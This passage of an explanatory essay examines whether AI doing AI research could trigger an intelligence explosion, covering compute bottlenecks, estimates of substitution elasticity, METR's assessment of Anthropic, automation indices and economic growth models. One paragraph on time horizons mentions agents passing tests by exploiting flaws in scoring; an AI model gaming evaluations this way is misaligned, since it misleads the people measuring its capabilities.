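| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 | 250,000 |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the software loop. When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, as before. When σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could have caused an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

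If σ is exactly 1, a shortage of chips slows progress but doesn't cap it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows that we then have to multiply the return to research by the share of research spending that goes to researchers instead of computing. The paper puts that share at about a third.

They apply this to OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of leading language models grew about threefold. That gives a return of just under 1, which falls to about 0.3 after the adjustment. All their other estimates also end up below 1.

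Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem much less, lowering their return from 4 to 3. If they had divided the 4 by three and left their later steps unchanged, their final figure would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. So the adjustment for experiments can by itself determine whether a model predicts an explosion.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data covered 27 company-years, because not all four companies existed for the whole period. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If computing power can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee. With a σ of 2, for example, a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of computing would raise computing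 power per employee by 2 percent.

They took staff numbers from a business database. Pay came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They priced computing at the rental rates for the chips each company had probably used. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

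If research depends on total computing power, the estimated σ is 2.58. Thinking could then replace a lot of computing, and a software explosion would be possible.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models. Training runs grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on computing, which suggests that people couldn't replace the experiments. When Whitfill and Wu count frontier-sized experiments instead of total computing power, they estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

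The results are similar without data from 2024, when AI may have started to help with research, or with data only from DeepMind, which has the best pay data. But the case for easy substitution depends on how computing prices are calculated. A different method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version based on total computing power has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ much, and it changed σ completely. The version with frontier-sized experiments also has a serious problem. It assumes that research computing is a third of training computing, so every company can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and one of the two inputs being compared never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong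 if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive in September 2026.

A σ of exactly zero is hard to believe. A company that could run only a fixed number of useful experiments would have no reason to keep adding researchers, but OpenAI and Anthropic increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Some of the new employees worked on products or operations, so the hiring doesn't rule out a low σ.

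### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson replied to the compute objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (April 2025). He argued that AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose experiments better and look for improvements that need no large experiments.

A company that can predict how a full-sized model will behave from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. But human researchers already use small experiments in this way, and Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

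More efficient software could also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If it takes half as much computing to train a given model, researchers can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of AI researchers, so λ again only has to exceed β, even if σ is low. This works only if useful experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with the leading models, the gain cancels out, because the same improvements also make the leading models better.

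Choosing experiments better has a more obvious limit. If one in ten of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, an AI with perfect judgement could get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. To go further, it would have to come up with better ideas than any the company was already testing.

Researchers can find some improvements with very little computing power. For example, they can often test better tools or instructions for an agent without training a new model. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. OpenAI says that GPT‑5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, made several of the changes that increased output from the same hardware. Such gains free up chips for experiments, but some soon reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program already using a chip at half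 its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five AI researchers about what would happen if AI did all AI research. They expected experiments to be a bottleneck but thought AI could learn much more from the same amount of computing. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Five guesses are weak evidence, but they show that someone can accept the compute objection and still expect a large speed-up.

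### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a good guide only if methods that work in small models also work in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that the most important algorithmic improvements of the past decade became much more valuable as training runs grew.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" investigates the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain, approximately, in the efficiency of training language models from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. In its experiments, researchers replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements produced a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying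 their individual effects. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, the total for small models stayed below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the size of 2023 training runs and estimate that switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Developers gained another 3.7-fold in efficiency by changing how they divided computing between larger models and more training data.

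Including the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured in doublings.

This is a problem for a software loop on fixed chips. If better algorithms help only when companies train larger models, AI researchers could make many discoveries that their companies can't use. They might also miss some of the best methods, because these look unimpressive in small tests.

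Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 1 to 100 increases capability from 100 to 10,000, but raising it to a million adds nothing more until the company gets more chips.

The same finding casts doubt on estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which makes each one twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of its size. The series' efficiency stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers, because nobody has discovered anything new, but appears to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs. Part of the threefold yearly improvement behind many estimates of the return to research might therefore come from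 larger training runs.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 3,360-fold total is a very long extrapolation. It depends heavily on how LSTMs would have improved with scale, and they might have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. The study also stops at 2023, before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

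Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the dependence on scale. Companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had reason to seek methods that work well in large training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have more reason to seek methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A software loop could then still be fast, but we could infer little about its speed from past progress.

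Davidson's argument for small experiments is also stronger than it might seem. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage by testing tiny models of several sizes and looking at the trend. However, they knew from history which design to test, while AI researchers would have to find such a design among many untested ideas.

### How much of the progress is better data

More thinking might also fail to speed up AI if progress depends on better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. When a new model learns more from the same amount of computing, that may be because its developers removed poor text or paid experts to write good examples. If AI agents doing research can't produce such data themselves, they will have to wait for people to provide it.

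Gundlach and colleagues left this question open because they didn't test different datasets. They cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by no more than about threefold, while the best new one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. They thought data were unlikely to explain most of the progress up to 2023, but newer datasets could matter more.

Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in the first stage of training probably gives a one-time boost. It may be easier to keep producing data for later stages, and AI could help design the tasks that models practice on. Such tasks are easiest to create where a computer can check the answers, as in programming. This approach also uses chips, because models have to attempt the tasks many times. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic improvements make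 existing data go further. If so, data might not become a bottleneck.

### The experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on existing data won't settle these questions, and they propose three experiments. The first is to train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and datasets, to separate the effects of better data and better methods. The second is for companies to give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. The third is to test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could run the most useful version of this test, because it needs a full-sized training run.

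Gundlach and colleagues have done a small-scale version of the test of whether improvements carry over. Random allocation of computing budgets still seems to be only a proposal. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to run them and warning that they would be expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, leaves shortages of computing power out of its model.

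Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper trial in which companies vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. This could also be more informative. In the earlier table, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, a difference that would be easy to miss in a noisy trial. With 100 times as many researchers, effort doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises 30-fold if it is 2. A company couldn't hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many agents on a small project, keep their computing power for experiments fixed and measure how much more they discover.

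## How much AI research AI agents do today

Until a company runs a trial like that, we have to judge how much agents speed up AI research from companies' own reports and the few outside checks of them. Most published figures measure how much of the work agents do. Very few measure whether models improve faster as a result, and the best of those dates from November 2026.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

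The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, according to METR's description, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

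One estimate is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", so it is weak evidence about work where the goal is unclear.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

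Taken literally, these numbers mean that AI alone hasn't quite doubled the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other changes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. This doesn't include any speedup from AI before October 2025.

Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in August, when it publicly described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of its report was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.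 The difference between the two descriptions is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

A year of data from one company can't show whether the faster pace will last. If an index normally rises 14 points a year, a single extra jump of 6 points makes that year look 1.4 times as fast, even if nothing else has changed. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and adding new unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

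METR says 1.9 might also be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had consistently done better on programming tests, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would suggest.

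Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

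METR also looked for shortages that could stop a software loop. It found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

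### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and less by working alone. The company's own figures from September fit this account. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

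"Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At this level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the level below, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research was at one of these two levels. None was at the top level, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use without human involvement.

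*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

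Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to rate AI's work is a risk and that companies have no standard method for measuring how much R&D work AI does, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. As of September, Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures but had not yet done so.

Even if every rating is right, the jump from 1 to 26 percent could make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose Claude could do 70 percent of the work on many tasks in February and 80 percent in August, and a task counts as "led" at 75 percent. All of those tasks would become "led" within six months, although Claude's contribution to each had grown by only a seventh.

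### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for AI that does clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company reports no outside check.

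By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Ranked by use of agents, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. These numbers fit with the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of research computing that OpenAI had reported in July. The 3.1 figure includes a full day of work even when an agent spends eight hours on the wrong approach. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

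OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents also failed some tasks of this length, so they completed well under half of them without help.

At OpenAI, agents mostly wrote code in January. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had ended its help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown, so we can't tell how many of the extra experiments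 were due to agents.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

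Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it the same code for training a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

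This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from code for expensive training runs. The task also suits agents unusually well, because someone else has set the goal and the agent can time every change to see whether it helped.

Research often lacks such a clear signal. Anthropic tried to test judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time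 in April 2026.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher did badly. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude might therefore help a researcher notice a mistake but be unable to steer a whole project.

In a more ambitious experiment, agents looked for ways to get a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring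 rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and METR has criticized its evidence before. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them. By October, staff who answered informal polls were saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR also treats as very weak evidence.

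### Tests by outsiders

Agents have a much easier job when people supply both the problem and the scoring rules. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used what they call shadow evaluations, in which agents investigate questions from research papers that aren't public yet, so they can't look up the answers.

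Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions from two such papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard on work that takes a different approach from their own. But the judges were people who knew the subject well, not a scoring program or another AI. The results also fit what Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves, since the agents could do the engineering but fell short on the rest of the research.

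METR's time horizons cover a much larger set of tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic cites horizons of about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. It says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

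METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. If the next two models can do tasks that take 30 and 100 hours, they will look much the same on the existing tests, so we can't use time horizons to check whether progress sped up later in 2026.

Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. An agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of 16-hour tasks but cheats in a third of those passes. Its horizon is above 16 hours if cheating counts as success, and below that if cheating counts as failure, because the model then passes only 40 percent.

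### Why more automation might not mean faster progress

Before METR published its assessment, the public data seemed to show that agents were doing far more research without making AI improve any faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026. Epoch AI's index supported him. The best score had risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, even though companies were using agents far more by the end of that period.

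METR's results are evidence against Naam's view, at least for Anthropic. They don't contradict Epoch AI's trend, because that trend covers released models from every company, while METR also had scores for models that only Anthropic could use. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is real and the company releases these models, the acceleration should start to show up in the public index.

Agents could be contributing to AI research even if the pace of progress holds steady. With diminishing returns to research, companies need more effort to keep up the same pace, and agents may be supplying it. Progress could also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, at around the time companies introduced reasoning models, and no acceleration on the fourth.

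Automating a large share of tasks might also not speed up research much, because the remaining tasks can limit the pace. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even code output only to a limited extent.

Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. If coding becomes instantaneous, the researcher can finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. They could write eight times as much only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of their time.

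Anthropic's researchers probably didn't, so a lot of the additional code is likely to be for work that wasn't worth doing before. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and clean-up jobs that people had put off for years. This work is useful, but if it had been crucial to building better models, someone would probably have done it already.

The same reasoning shows how Anthropic's staff could be right that they are 12 times as productive while the company improves its models only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if 55 percent of the work becomes 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes about twice as fast.

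Even if the pace doubles, the acceleration won't necessarily sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index had raised research productivity by about 9 percent, less than the roughly 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

The companies' reports give some idea of what still holds their research back. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, chips seem to be scarce. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Increased use on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

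## How automation of research and production could make the whole economy accelerate

If an AI company improves its models twice as fast, the economy won't grow twice as fast unless AI also does much of the work outside AI companies, such as designing chips and building and running factories. If it does, the whole economy could accelerate, even if the software loop were too weak to keep speeding up on its own.

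### Machines that replace workers

The economic loop is weak today because investment adds machines but hardly any workers. If capital earns 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, doubling the machines with the same workforce raises output by only 32 percent in the standard growth model, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. Each round of investment therefore funds a proportionally smaller next round.

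In farming societies, more output led to more people, because extra food kept more children alive. In rich countries, however, birth rates have mostly fallen as incomes have risen. AI could restore the link between output and labour, because investment in chips and robots would add workers as well as tools. Doubling both workers and tools doubles output, so the next round of investment can double too.

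This gives fast growth at a steady rate. Growth accelerates if the economy also gets better at making things as it grows, for example through research, because doubling the inputs then more than doubles output. But growth may not need to accelerate forever to be explosive. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that AI labour could expand quickly enough to push growth above 30 percent a year even if doubling all inputs only doubles output.

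### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues combine the software, hardware and economic loops in one condition. Growth becomes explosive, which in their paper means faster than exponential, if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in one of the three kinds of research. If β is 3.1, research effort must grow by 3.1 percent to keep technology improving by 1 percent, so 1/β is the return to research. α is capital's share of income, and 1−α is labour's share.

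We can see where the condition comes from by tracing the effects of a 1 percent increase in AI labour. AI labour here is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by software efficiency.

- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, so software eventually improves by f_S/β_S percent. Hardware research works the same way.
- In production, output rises by f_Y percent once investment in buildings and other equipment has caught up. The extra output buys f_Y percent more chips.
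- Other technology improves by f_A/β_A percent, which raises output. Some of that output goes into capital, which raises output again. If labour's share is 0.6, these rounds multiply the first gain by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and the result also buys more chips.

The sum is the percentage by which AI labour grows in response to the original 1 percent increase. If the sum is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the one before.

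With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

| Where AI automates tasks | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |

Fully automating software research alone would reach the boundary exactly, but fully automating other research alone would fall short because it contributes only 0.54.

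Hardware research matters so much because chips have improved far more than research effort has grown. This pattern may not continue as engineers approach the physical limits of today's chips. If β_H rose to 1, AI would have to do 28 percent of tasks everywhere instead of 13 percent, or all of hardware research if it did nothing else.

These thresholds are easy to misread. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, but people still supervised that work, and almost all of it was software research, where the threshold is 100 percent. Meeting the condition also doesn't mean that the acceleration would be fast. A total of 1.01 is enough, but it might take decades for anyone to notice the effect. And if AI works only on chips, chips improve explosively, but output doesn't accelerate with them unless AI also helps to produce goods or improve other technology.

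### The six-year simulation

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get singular growth within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else.

By the condition above, the loops in this case have a combined strength of 1.33. Software research contributes 1, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.03. Software alone would improve at a constant percentage rate, but the 5 percent automation elsewhere makes growth accelerate, mostly through hardware research.

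The result depends heavily on the return to software research. If the return is 0.67 instead of 1, the total falls to 0.99 and there is no singularity. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, the total rises to 1.53. With the return of about 0.3 that Ho and Whitfill calculated after allowing for experiments, the total is 0.63. This is probably too low here, because the number of chips available for experiments would grow with the economy.

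The six years start only once AI does all software research, which it does not yet do at Anthropic or OpenAI. The condition also leaves out delays. A new chip factory takes years to build, so perhaps two generations of factories could be built before the singularity, and near the end the economy would have to double in less time than it takes to build one. I would therefore not use the simulation to predict dates. It is more useful as evidence that a little automation outside software could turn steady AI progress into accelerating progress.

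### The race between bottlenecks and automation

The thresholds in the table apply if AI's tasks stay equally important however cheap AI labour becomes. With weak links, those tasks become less important as AI labour gets cheaper, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in hardware research, just enough for an explosion, and then becomes 100 times as productive at those tasks while people become no more productive at theirs. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, another 1 percent of AI labour now raises research effort by 0.0025 percent, compared with 0.2 percent at the start, so the loop's strength has fallen from 1 to about 0.01. To bring it back to 1, AI would have to do about 96 percent of the tasks, or about 84 percent if all the researchers it displaced moved to the remaining ones.

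Fast enough automation can overcome these bottlenecks, as Davidson and colleagues find. To get an idea of how fast, suppose that AI labour is almost free and that displaced researchers move to the tasks AI can't do. Research effort is then proportional to

1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

where f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If σ is 0.5, halving people's share of the tasks makes research effort four times as large.

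Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. At that pace, research effort would grow by about 3.5 percent a year. If AI took over half the remaining tasks each year, effort would grow fourfold a year, but that rate would stay constant. For growth to keep accelerating, people's share of the tasks must fall at an increasing rate or reach zero.

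More copies of the same AI aren't enough to keep progress accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises models in which AI only gets more efficient, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. A million copies of an AI that can't choose a good research direction have the same problem, and they help only if they can speed up the research that makes the next model capable of choosing one.

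### Factories that build factories

Chips need buildings, electricity and machine tools, so the economic loop eventually depends on physical production. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how production might speed up in three stages. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and use today's physical technology to build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. This last stage is much more speculative, since the estimated speed is based on comparisons with living things and nobody has built the technology.

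*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year. It uses US government data on what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, with each supplying what the others need.

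According to Binder, today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without extra workers. If robots could staff the factories, investors could put much more of the output into expansion. The one-year doubling time assumes that nearly all output goes into growth. If half the output went to people instead, the economy would double about every 20 months. If it also stopped burning fossil fuels, it would grow more slowly still.

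Building the first robots could pay off quickly. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it runs nonstop. His calculation leaves out the price of the AI that controls the robot, but he expects that price to be low soon after such AI exists.

The economy would grow more slowly during the transition to robots than after it was complete. Binder simulates an economy that starts with today's industries and suddenly gets AI that can do all human work. In the simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

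Binder's answer to the weak-link argument is that displaced workers can do the tasks that robots can't. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This works better in manufacturing than it would in research or medicine, because workers can learn many factory jobs in weeks or months. Binder is also counting physical output, so haircuts and childcare might become very expensive without limiting how many factories robots can build.

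The estimate is conservative because it assumes that nobody improves on the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around human workers. Companies in a fast-growing economy would choose different equipment. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, discusses why they would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If capital doubles every year, a factory that lasts ten years is a much better investment than one that lasts fifty but costs twice as much.

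Other parts of his argument are more optimistic. He assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also control machines well enough to do physical work. Data on what industries buy from each other show how much aluminium an aircraft needs, but not how quickly a supplier could expand if its orders doubled every year.

Robots themselves are an example of this problem. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average across all types. Suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, can support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times current output, which is therefore roughly 17,000 a year. Reaching 10 million a year would take about 28 years if production doubled every three years, and about nine if it doubled every year. Suppliers can build more factories,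 but production can't rise far above the current trend until those factories open.

### The growth figures from GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, simulates how investment, automation and economic output feed into one another. Investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective compute. More effective compute raises both the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. AI, people and capital then produce output, and an imaginary planner chooses how much of it to reinvest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

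Potlogea and Ho report that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them. They were surprised that growth sped up so much before full automation.

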